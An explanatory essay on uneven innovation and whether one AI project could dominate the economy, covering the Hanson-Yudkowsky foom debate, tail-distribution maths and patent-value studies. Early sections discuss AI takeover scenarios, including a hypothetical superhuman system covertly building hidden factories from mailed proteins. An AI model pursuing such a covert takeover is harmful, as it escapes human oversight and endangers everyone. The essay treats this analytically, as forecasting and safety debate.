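# How unevenly innovation arrives, and whether one project could come to dominate an economy

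## The claim that one project could outgrow everyone else

Innovation, the introduction of new or better products and ways of making them, arrives unevenly. Most improvements are small, a few are large, and the gains reach some firms and countries long before others. One forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on how uneven innovation can get. In this forecast, a single project, meaning one organisation or one tightly run alliance that develops a technology under common control, makes an advance so large that the project outgrows the rest of the world economy. Critics answer that progress has nearly always come in many small pieces, which spread quickly and left their makers with a minor part of the gains.

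Progress is lumpy when a large part of it comes from a few big advances. In the debate over AI, the term is mainly associated with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they first clashed in June 2008. The main series of posts ran through that November and December. They argued in person in 2011, and the institute collected the whole exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, runaway gain in one system's ability. By Hanson's account, both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, and both thought it would more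 likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By 1962, Engelbart had understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that plan. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the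 team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

In a 2014 Overcoming Bias post responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that a project starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can take over only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined. Better software may well speed up the writing of better software, but the project gains little advantage if this feedback is nearly as strong outside it. Hanson compared the idea of one project taking over to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" was coming, who might have pictured a single blacksmith forging one.

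Yudkowsky's case rests on a feedback loop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his definition of a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, that leaves one system far cleverer than anything else around. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, explains the reasoning with a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects a fixed amount *m* per period, so the total after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. An investor who reinvests it earns in proportion to the total so far, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows with compound interest as e^(*mt*). He argued that human technology already grows roughly exponentially, although human brains stay the same. If each discovery also improves the researcher, growth should either fizzle out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or shoot upward. Steady growth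 between these extremes would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

This does not explain why the gain would stay with one project, a point Hanson pressed. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems of different design cannot easily trade what they have learned. Two programs that independently form a concept of an apple effectively store it in different languages, and an improvement to one program's code is of little use to a program with a different design. Human brains would be the least able to use such improvements. Yudkowsky based this argument on the AI of 2008, when rival projects had little in common internally, so the premise may need revising as designs change.

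The two positions therefore do not directly oppose each other. Hanson wrote in March 2018 that unusual lumpiness was the "main reason" he could see for expecting progress to concentrate in one place, since a team that made one big advance might jump far ahead. Yudkowsky's loop could produce a long lead from many modest steps, provided the same system gained them all. Yet he has also treated big jumps as support. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted a Go-playing program's rapid rise to superhuman strength as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one large case is weak evidence about innovation in general.

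### Three things that "dominate" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether one project could dominate an economy comes from different meanings of "dominate". In business, it usually means leading a market. A bicycle maker that outsells all its competitors dominates in this sense, even if it barely affects the rest of the economy. Politicians often mean something similar. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) links American AI dominance to faster innovation, new infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports.

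A much stronger claim is that one party could come to produce a large share of all output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) develops this claim carefully, first for countries and then for companies. If all economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes never change. If growth instead speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could happen once machines supply the labour and output can buy more machines, the biggest economy pulls away and ends with over 99% of the total. To do this alone, a country needs more than half of world output at the start. A country with only a quarter cannot pull away, because the other three quarters can trade among themselves and behave as one bigger economy.

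In its strongest sense, dominance means the power to overrule everyone else. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage in technology and other things sufficient for complete world domination, and "singleton" for a single project that ends up ruling the world. Forethought treats military superiority as the more obvious route to that position and a huge share of output as one peaceful route.

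A project can dominate in one sense but not another. A firm can lead its market while accounting for a tenth of a percent of the economy. Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman system might order a few proteins by mail and use them to build hidden factories, a takeover that would not show up in output statistics beforehand. Hanson replied that this might take more than a few proteins. Evidence about firms and national incomes therefore bears directly on market leadership and output share. It bears on the power to overrule others only to the extent that this power has to be funded by a growing economy.

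### Four links from a big advance to a dominant project

To outgrow everyone else by the economic route, a project must make a large advance that others cannot soon match, keep much of the resulting gain for itself, and have that gain extend over much of the economy. On Overcoming Bias in 2016, Hanson described a similar forecast, which he doubted, in which small teams that share little produce innovations of exceptional size and generality, capture a large fraction of world income, and hold on to it for a significant time. Each of these conditions has its own historical evidence, so a reader can accept one and doubt another.

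Economists often study the size of innovations through patents. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, granted in return for a public description of how it works. If someone patents a better hinge for folding bicycles, rival makers can read the description but must wait for the patent to expire or pay to use the hinge. Later patents that build on the hinge will refer back to the original. These references are called forward citations, and researchers use their number as a rough sign of the invention's importance.

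Patent values and citation counts are both skewed. Most are small and a few are very large, so the average is well above the typical value. Book sales are similar, with a few bestsellers and many titles that sell a few hundred copies. Skew alone does not answer Hanson's question, because the many small items may still make up most of the total. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of the best locomotive's performance over time, where the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement.

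The wiki entry *Lumpiness* distinguishes two ways in which progress might consist of many small insights. Each insight may improve the product a little, or most may have no visible effect until the last one completes the set. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post gave the first atomic bomb as an example of the second: no single improvement along the way raised the yield above zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Ideas can arrive steadily while performance jumps, so counts of ideas and measurements of performance need separate treatment.

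A project's lead is the time a follower needs to reach its present level. Early in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the best competitor's margin over the rest. The margin narrows when information leaks or when competitors share standards or depend on one another's inputs. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when a resource is easy to seize and defend. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He gave this factor much of his attention.

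Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they can copy. Forethought regards this as the most serious objection to its own argument. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of performance against computing power, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to a model, others can also train their own models on its answers.

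Keeping the gain is separate from keeping the lead. Suppose the new hinge saves bicycle makers 20 euros on each bicycle and the inventor charges them 8 euros to use it. The inventor's appropriability ratio *a*, the share of the cost saving that the innovator at first keeps as profit, is 8/20, or 0.4. The makers and their customers get the rest. Engineers elsewhere may also learn from the published patent without paying, which economists call a spillover. The second and third links conflict here. A project that hides its advance protects its lead but, as Hanson noted in 2014, forgoes the revenue that would help it grow. Selling widely earns the project more but also lets others gain more.

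The last link, coverage of the economy, requires two measures, value added and productivity. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells 1,000 euros of bread and pays 400 for flour and electricity has added 600. National output, or GDP, is essentially the sum of value added across all producers, so value added is the right measure of a firm's share of the economy. Using sales would count the flour twice. Productivity is output per unit of input. If a new oven raises the output of four hours of work from 200 loaves to 300, labour productivity rises from 50 to 75 loaves an hour. Part of that rise comes from spending on the oven. Total factor productivity accounts for this by dividing output by labour and capital combined.

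How much of the economy an advance covers can matter more than how far it cuts costs. If an advance cuts costs by 30% in an industry that makes up 2% of national output, and its owner keeps half the saving, the owner's profit is 0.3% of national output (0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5). The same advance across half the economy would bring in 7.5%. Hanson's 2016 argument centres on this breadth. A Go program, he argued, covers as narrow a range of tasks as most software products, while a machine of near-human ability would cover a range more like a whole nation's, and nations grow far more steadily than firms because they pool the work of many teams.

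Even a company with a monopoly on the best AI would find it hard to outgrow everyone else. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company had somehow acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories, and had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would need to double every month to pass that total (nine doublings give $512 trillion). Forethought's article estimated a doubling time of about a year after human-level AI arrives, which would bring $1 trillion to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The article rates the outcome unlikely but plausible, and a later note raises the odds somewhat on the grounds that the relevant AI would be well past human level by then.

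### What past cases can tell a forecaster

Hanson forecasts from base rates, meaning he uses how often something has happened in comparable past cases as a first estimate for a new one. He thinks one startling AI result should change a forecast only slightly, about as much as one big earthquake changes the estimate of how often big earthquakes occur, though two in a row would count for more.

Yudkowsky disputed which past cases count as "comparable". He accepted that past cases are more reliable than detailed planning when the new problem has the same causes as the old ones, but not when the causes change. Decades of steady improvement in computer chips depended on human engineers thinking at human speed, so the trend is a poor guide to a world where the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. Hanson also thought past patterns could fail. Asked in 2008 whether the long pattern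 of economic growth would hold through the next great transition, he put the chance that it would not at between a quarter and a half.

Forecasters also cannot simply multiply the base rates for the four links. Most large inventions are not also general and hard to copy, but these properties may go together in an advance that speeds up its owner's research. Such an advance is large partly because it is general, and it also lengthens its owner's lead. If the properties do go together, multiplying the base rates would understate the chance that all four links hold.

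## How the shape of a distribution decides what the largest item holds

Some quantities cluster around a typical value, while others spread over an enormous range. Newman compares people's heights with the populations of American towns in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. New York, with 8 million people in the 2000 census, was at least 150,000 times as large as the smallest town. Town populations are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution. Whether one item in such a distribution is larger than all the others combined depends on how slowly large values become rare and on how many items there are.

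In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance that an item exceeds *x* is (*x*/*m*)^(−α), where *m* is the smallest value and α is the tail index. Doubling *x* halves that chance when α = 1 and cuts it to an eighth when α = 3. Estimates for innovation fall on both sides of 1. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the financial returns on patents and 3 to 5 for patent citations. Newman and many others quote the exponent of the density curve instead, which is α + 1, so an exponent of 2.5 in their papers is a tail index of 1.5.

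### Pareto tails with a finite mean

When α is above 1, the mean is finite and the share of the top items follows in two steps. A fraction *q* = (*x*/*m*)^(−α) of the items exceeds *x*. Those items hold (*x*/*m*)^(1−α) of the total, because counting each item by its size raises the exponent by one. The first equation gives *x*/*m* = *q*^(−1/α), and putting this into the second gives the share of the top fraction *q*:

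share = *q*^(1−1/α)

At α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so the top 1% hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%. At α = 3 the exponent is 2/3, and the top 1% hold about 5%. Newman estimated an α close to 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, which would give the richest fifth 86% of the wealth.

The top 1% of a million items is 10,000 items, so its share doesn't show how much the largest one holds. The largest of *n* items is roughly the value that only one item in *n* exceeds. Setting the fraction of items larger than *x*, (*x*/*m*)^(−α), equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = *m* × *n*^(1/α). The total grows in proportion to *n*, so the largest item's share shrinks roughly as *n*^(1/α−1). Dividing Newman's exact formula for the average largest value by the average total gives the constant factor, which is about 0.9 for both α = 1.5 and α = 3. The largest of a million items therefore holds about 0.9%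 at α = 1.5 and about 0.01% at α = 3. These averages overstate the typical share because a few enormous maxima pull them up. At α = 1.5, the largest item holds less than about 0.4% in half of all samples.

By this arithmetic, a project that owned the single best of a million innovations would own less than 1% of their combined value, even though α = 1.5 is a very heavy tail. It would need thousands of the top innovations to own a fifth of the value. The number of innovations matters as much as the tail. With the same α but only a hundred innovations, the best one would hold about 19% of the total value on average.

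When α is close to 1, the largest item's share falls very slowly as the number of items, *n*, grows. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, gives a rough argument that at exactly α = 1 the share falls only as 1/ln *n*, which is about 7% for a million items.

### When the mean is infinite

The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. If the items are sorted into size bands, each starting at ten times the value of the one before, then each band contains 10^(−α) times as many items as the previous band. Each item is about ten times as large, so the band adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean. At α = 1.5 each band adds about a third as much as the previous one, and the contributions sum to a finite number. At α = 0.7 each band adds twice as much, so the sum grows without limit.

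Any sample still has a finite average, but Newman points out that this average is a poor guide to the next sample because it jumps whenever an unusually large item appears.

When α is below 1, the largest item's share of the total varies from one sample to the next, but it does not tend to shrink as the sample grows. The largest item's typical size grows as *n*^(1/α), which is faster than *n*, and the total grows at the same rate because a few giants make up most of it. At α = 0.7, taking ten times as many items multiplies both by about 27. Nguyen (2018) sets out the theorems behind this in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*. Bingham and Teugels proved in 1981 that the expected ratio of the total to the largest item tends to 1/(1−α), which is about 3.3 at α = 0.7. The largest item therefore holds, on average, at least 30% of the total. O'Brien had shown in 1980 that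 the share shrinks to zero if and only if the mean is finite.

Nguyen, who was studying interference between phone masts, added that a lower α always gives the largest item a greater share. As α approaches zero, the largest item holds almost everything. These results assume independent draws. If large values come in clusters, *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series* (2023) replaces the 1 in the formula's numerator with a term for the clustering. That may matter for innovations, since one breakthrough often sets off others.

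### Why a real economy cuts the tail off

Patent values cannot follow a distribution with an infinite mean at every scale. If every patent were worth at least $10,000 and α were 0.7, the most valuable of ten million patents would typically be worth $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Among a hundred million patents, the most valuable would be worth 27 times as much, which nobody could pay. The tail must therefore fall off faster or end somewhere below that level.

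In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out that a company's sales cannot exceed GDP and a war cannot kill more people than exist, so the true means are finite. Observations almost never come near the limit, though, and below it the capped and uncapped tails look the same. To account for the cap, an analyst can delete everything above it and rescale the rest, move the excess to the cap, or transform the data so the tail bends smoothly. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth version. They found that deleting the excess gives a higher mean, particularly when α is below 1.

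In the patent example, deleting everything above $100 trillion gives an average value of about $23 million per patent. Lowering that cap to $10 trillion halves the average to about $12 million, although no one has ever seen a patent near either limit. With the lower cap, ten million patents would total about $120 trillion, and the largest could hold no more than about 9%. Choosing the cap therefore settles much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky in advance, because the forecast of a dominant project depends on the possibility that one advance is worth a large part of world output.

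### The lognormal alternative

Silverberg and Verspagen found that patent data as a whole resemble a lognormal distribution, though they judged the tails to be fatter. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, determines how skewed the quantity is. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean.

The share of the top fraction *q* has a simple form here too. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve at which the top fraction begins, which is 2.33 for the top 1%. Counting each item by its size slides the whole curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its width. The threshold then lies only *z* − σ above the new middle, and the share of the total beyond it is

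share = Φ(σ − *z*)

where Φ(*y*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *y*. The formula follows from the expressions for the number of items and their sum above a threshold in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014). The top 1% hold about 9% at σ = 1 and about 37% at σ = 2.

A small sample from a broad lognormal can look like one from an infinite-mean distribution. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, found this in electric currents through thin insulating barriers, where a few spots can carry most of the current. As the number of items *n* grows, the total approaches *n* times the mean and the largest item's share shrinks. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, put the boundary between these two behaviours at about *n* = e^(σ²/2), which is about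 7 items at σ = 2 and about 3,000 at σ = 4.

They also showed how this can mislead. In random samples of 1% or less of Colombian workers, they measured a 7% wage premium in larger municipalities, and chance alone produced a premium of the same size. A bigger group is more likely to include one extremely high earner, who raises its average. Comparing innovation per inventor in a large field and a small one could mislead in the same way.

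Lognormal and Pareto tails can be hard to tell apart. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line, while a lognormal steepens steadily. When σ is large, the lognormal steepens too slowly to notice. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, calculated that at σ = 3.4 the apparent exponent rises by no more than 0.3 while the values grow a thousandfold. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, plotted 100 values each from a Pareto, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

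Nearly the same process can produce either distribution. If items keep growing or shrinking by random percentages, their sizes become lognormal. Malevergne and colleagues explain that adding even a tiny floor, which stops small items from vanishing, makes the upper tail Pareto.

Two distributions can give the top 1% of items the same share of the total and still differ greatly in their largest item. A lognormal with σ = 1.54 and a Pareto with α = 1.5 both give the top 1% about 22%. In a typical sample of a million items, however, the largest holds about 0.4% of the total under the Pareto and 0.05% under the lognormal. With a billion items, the largest item's share is more than a hundred times greater under the Pareto. A forecast of the largest future innovation therefore depends on a part of the distribution where there are few or no observations.

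### Estimating the tail index

Fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot is an unreliable way to measure α. Newman generated a million numbers with α = 1.5, and the fitted line gave 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. A method that Bruce Hill published in 1975 gave 1.500.

The Hill estimator uses the items above a chosen cut-off to estimate α for a Pareto tail. Each item is divided by the cut-off, and the average natural logarithm of these ratios estimates 1/α. Suppose five patents are worth more than 10 million euros, at 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80 million. Their ratios to the cut-off are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, whose logarithms average 0.89, so the estimate of α is 1/0.89, or 1.12. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of items, or 0.5 here, so five patents are too few to show whether α is above or below 1. If the most valuable patent had been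 worth 160 million instead of 80, the estimate would have been 0.97.

Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations for a usable estimate. Choosing the cut-off is harder. A cut-off that is too low biases the estimate by including items outside the Pareto tail, while one that is too high leaves few items and increases the error. A common check is to repeat the estimate at many cut-offs and look for a range where it stays level. Clauset and colleagues prefer the cut-off that brings the fitted curve closest to the data, and they found that this works well with about 1,000 or more items in the tail. They also warn that the estimator returns a value of α even when the tail is not a Pareto.

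A large sample helped settle a dispute over the sizes of American cities. One economist had found that they were lognormal, and another that the largest cities followed a Pareto distribution. Malevergne and colleagues applied a more powerful test to the same census data. For the 1,000 or so largest cities, which contain over half the population, the Hill estimate stayed level at about 1.4, whereas it had no level stretch in artificial lognormal samples. The lognormal fitted the smaller cities better, so each economist had been right about part of the range.

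### Narrow fields and broad aggregates

The number of items also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of a field. Suppose a hundred fields of equal weight each double their output in one year out of a hundred, on average, and otherwise stand still. Any one field typically goes decades without progress and then doubles in a single year. Across all hundred, about one field doubles in an average year, which adds 1% to the total, and five or more double in the same year only about once in three centuries. Hanson's comparison of machine intelligence with the abilities of a whole nation relies on this kind of averaging.

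How much independent ups and downs cancel when many items are combined depends on the tail of the distribution. Gabaix considers an economy of a million equal firms whose output varies independently by 12% a year. The percentage variation in total output shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of firms, so total output varies by only 0.012%. Real firm sizes have a tail index α close to 1, and with the actual sizes of American firms in 2008 he obtained 0.63%, about fifty times as much. For α between 1 and 2, the variation shrinks in proportion to *N*^(1/α−1), as does the largest item's share. If the jumps in different fields had α = 1.5, combining a thousand fields would cut the unevenness to a tenth, whereas with thin-tailed jumps it would fall to about a thirtieth. With α below 1, combining more fields would not reduce the unevenness, and the largest jump would keep its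 share of the total.

The size of a jump also depends on how the fields are weighted. The atomic bomb was a modest step for military technology if the average also covers boots, trucks and radios, but a huge one if the measure is the power to end a war. Averaging smooths out jumps only if the fields jump at different times. An advance that improved most fields in the same year would move the aggregate about as much as it moved each field, however many fields were included.

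## What single patents and inventions have been worth

Nobody keeps a register of what inventions turned out to be worth, so economists rely on indirect evidence, such as the fees that owners pay to keep patents in force, the prices owners would accept, later citations, the wording of patents, and share prices on the days when the patent office grants them. All of these methods show that a small share of inventions holds much of the value, but their estimates of how much differ. They differ most for the few most valuable inventions, on which the forecast of a dominant project depends.

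### What owners pay and what they would accept

Patent owners generally have to pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, and the fees usually rise as the patent ages. Owners presumably keep paying only as long as they expect the protection to bring in more than the fee. Researchers can therefore estimate the distribution of patent values from the fees and the number of patents that owners abandon at each age.

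Vigil and Zhang (2022), in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements*, summarise the main renewal studies for use in patent lawsuits. In a 1986 study of patents from the 1950s to the 1970s, Ariel Pakes estimated that the top 10% held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The bottom half held between 2% and 7%. From Mark Schankerman's 1998 study of French patents by field, Vigil and Zhang calculate that the top 10% held 55% of the value in pharmaceuticals, 61% in chemicals, 76% in mechanical engineering and at least 80% in electronics.

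Renewal decisions are weak evidence about the most valuable patents because renewal fees are low. Keeping a German patent of 1977 in force for its full term cost DM 16,075, which an owner would pay whether the patent was worth DM 50,000 or DM 50 million. Estimates for the top of the distribution therefore depend on the curve the researcher assumes. For electronics, Vigil and Zhang drew a lognormal (σ = 2.12) through the 95th and 99th percentiles that Schankerman had reported, and calculated from it that the top 10% of patents held 80% of the value. Studies of the same field can also disagree widely. A 2011 renewal study of European pharmaceutical patents by Deng put the share of the top 10% at about 85%, against the 55% that follows from Schankerman's figures.

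Dietmar Harhoff, F. M. Scherer and Katrin Vopel surveyed owners of patents with German applications from 1977 who had paid every fee until the patents expired in 1995. Each owner was asked for the lowest price at which they would have sold the patent, had they known from the start how profitable it would be. The owners chose among five ranges, from under DM 40,000 to over DM 5 million, and interviews added detail on the most valuable patents.

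Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared the survey with data on university licences, start-up companies and new drugs. The last column below gives their estimate of the tail index α from roughly the most valuable quarter of each data set.

| Data | Number of items | Share of the top 10% | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, survey | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
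| American inventions with German patents, survey | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard University licence income | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licence income of six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
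| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

There are eight datasets, counting the two groups of drugs as one. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude from the range of 48% to 93% that a research programme with many failures may still be a good one, since a few successes supply most of the return. They also conclude that luck still affects the total return of even a very large portfolio of projects.

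The survey answers are guesses about hypothetical sales, made many years after the patent application. The sample leaves out every patent that its owner had let lapse, so the full set of patents would be more skewed than the 88% figure suggests. The researchers knew only that the most valuable American patents fell in an open-ended top range. They assumed an average value of $200 million for these patents and then $250 million, which is why the share runs from 81% to 85%.

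The skew also depends on what counts as one item. Several patents often protect one drug, so a list of drugs combines some less valuable patents with more valuable ones. Scherer and colleagues give this as one reason why the values of drugs look less skewed than those of patents. They suspect another reason is that the data apply the same profit margin to every drug, although the best-selling drugs probably have higher margins.

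The listed companies show how much can depend on a single item. An investor who had put $1,000 into each of the 110 companies, keeping the money in the NASDAQ index until each share came on sale, would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995, compared with $501,908 from the index alone. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen made up 39% of the $534,580. The researchers' first search had missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. If it had been included, Microsoft would have made up about a fifth of the portfolio.

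### Citations and the wording of patents

Citation counts are free to collect and available for millions of patents. In a 1990 study of CT scanner patents, Manuel Trajtenberg reasoned that an invention must have proved valuable if later patents keep citing its patent.

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) describes how badly citation counts can mislead about a patent's importance. American patents have listed citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent has its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A patent on a way of swinging on a swing, issued in 2002 to a five-year-old, had eleven, several of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA. Patent examiners add many citations themselves, so a citation does not prove that the later inventor learned from the earlier one.

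Kelly and colleagues replaced citations with the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. For each pair of patents, they calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1 from the words the two have in common. Rare words count for more, and a word's rarity depends only on the patents that came before the earlier of the two. "Alternating current" therefore counts heavily when they compare Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 with a later one, although the phrase became common afterwards. A patent's importance is then a ratio:

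importance = (total similarity to patents of the next 10 years) / (total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years)

A patent scores high on the text measure if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. To test the measure, Kelly and colleagues compiled about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by the text measure and above 54% by citations. Adjusting for the year of issue raised the figures to 78% for text and 75% for citations. The text measure placed the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

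Kelly and colleagues call a patent a breakthrough if its adjusted score is in the top 10%. Breakthroughs per person came in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, brought the telephone and electric light. Plastics and other chemicals were prominent in the second, from 1920 to 1935. The third began in 1985 and consists mainly of computing, genetics and telecommunications. When breakthroughs per person are one standard deviation higher, productivity grows 0.5 to 2 percentage points faster per year over the next decade.

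The waves are evidence that important inventions cluster in time, but poor evidence of how large any one invention was. By this definition one patent in ten is a breakthrough, about 900,000 in all, and the scores don't measure value in money. The lists of top patents do show that a famous invention can involve many patents. Kelly and colleagues count thirteen telephone patents among the top 1%, and thirteen high-scoring patents come from Enrico Fermi's work on the nuclear reactor.

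### Share prices on the day of the grant

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses share prices to estimate what 1.8 million American patents, granted to publicly traded companies between 1926 and 2010, were worth to their owners. This value can differ from a patent's scientific importance. IBM's 2001 patent on reserving a place in an aeroplane's lavatory queue has 21 citations, which puts it in the top fifth of patents from its year, but IBM stopped paying to renew it.

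The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays. Kogan and colleagues took the change in the company's share price from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the change in the market as a whole. By comparing these days with ordinary ones, they estimated that patent news causes only about 1.5% of the variance in what remains. They assumed that the patent's contribution follows the positive half of a bell curve, which has a thin tail. This assumption let them calculate an average patent value for any observed price change. They multiplied that value by the company's market value, divided it among the patents the company received that day, and multiplied by 2.27. The last step allows for what investors had already expected, since about 56% of applications succeed.

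The formula's estimate of a patent's value depends very little on how far the share price moves. Suppose a company worth $1 billion receives one patent, and its three-day returns normally have a standard deviation of 5%. If the share price does not move, the formula values the patent at $10.9 million. If the price jumps by 20%, adding $200 million to the company's market value, the estimate rises only to $13.7 million, because the formula attributes nearly all of the jump to unrelated news. That is sensible for the typical patent, but it would undervalue a breakthrough. When Amazon received its patent on personal recommendations in November 2001, its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its value. Kogan and colleagues found no other likely cause in the news.

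Since price changes matter so little, a patent's estimated value depends mostly on the size of its owner. Kogan and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation and Growth"* reports an average value per patent of $0.3 million for the smallest fifth of companies by market value and $19.1 million for the largest fifth, in 1982 dollars.

Kogan and colleagues' estimates are probably too high overall. In a survey of 7,752 European patents that they use for comparison, inventors put the minimum price of 68% below €1 million. Kogan and colleagues could also use fewer than a third of the roughly 6.3 million patents that the patent office granted from 1926 to 2010. The rest belonged to individuals, private companies, universities, governments and foreign companies without an American listing, such as Hoffmann-La Roche, or did not match a company in the share-price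 records.

### A lognormal fitted to 1.8 million patents

Kogan and colleagues report a median patent value of $3.2 million and a mean of $10.4 million. These two figures determine a lognormal distribution, because its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median. Here the ratio is 3.2, whose natural logarithm is 1.17, so σ² is 2.34 and σ is about 1.53. The distribution's other percentiles are then predictions that can be tested against the data.

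| Position in the distribution | Estimated value ($ million) | Lognormal with σ = 1.53 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 75th percentile | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 90th percentile | 22 | 23 |
| 95th percentile | 38 | 40 |
| 99th percentile | 121 | 113 |

The curve fits closely above the median but is far off at the bottom, where real patents are worth less than it predicts. By the share formula for a lognormal, the top 1% of patents should hold Φ(1.53 − 2.33), or about 21%, of the total value, and the top 10% about 60%. In an updated version of the data that runs to 2019 and covers 2.8 million patents, Vigil and Zhang found that the top 10% held between 52% and 60% in each of the four fields Schankerman had studied.

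The largest patent would be worth roughly $5.5 billion, the value that only one patent in 1.8 million exceeds. That value is 4.87 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, or $3.2 million × e^(1.53 × 4.87). All the patents together are worth about $18.7 trillion (1.8 million × $10.4 million), so the largest would hold about 0.03% of the total, and the hundred most valuable would together hold only about 1%.

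The published standard deviation of $32 million puts an upper limit on the estimated value of any patent in the data, whether or not the values are lognormal. If a single patent caused all of the variance, its value would be about $32 million × √1,800,000, or $43 billion, which is 0.23% of the total.

This limit applies to the estimates, not to the patents' true values. Each estimate averages over everything a given price change might mean, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. Kogan and colleagues repeated the work with other assumptions, including a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1. The median fell to $1.5 million and the 99th percentile to $60 million, but the ratio between them barely changed, from 38 to 39. The spread comes mainly from differences in company size, whichever tail the researchers assume for patent values. A good lognormal fit to these estimates therefore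 doesn't show whether the true values have a lognormal tail.

### What valuable patents do for their owners and rivals

Kogan and colleagues also divided the total value of the patents each company received in a year by the company's assets, then compared companies over the next five years. A company one standard deviation higher on this measure, equivalent to patents worth about 12% of its assets, had 4.6% higher profits, 3.2% higher output and 2.5% more employees after five years. When its competitors' patents were one standard deviation more valuable, its profits were 3.8% lower and its output 5.1% lower.

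When Kogan and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead of share prices, the gains to the owner were roughly half as large and the losses to rivals disappeared. They suggest that citations reflect the knowledge that spreads to other companies, whereas share prices reflect the profit a patent brings its owner, partly at competitors' expense.

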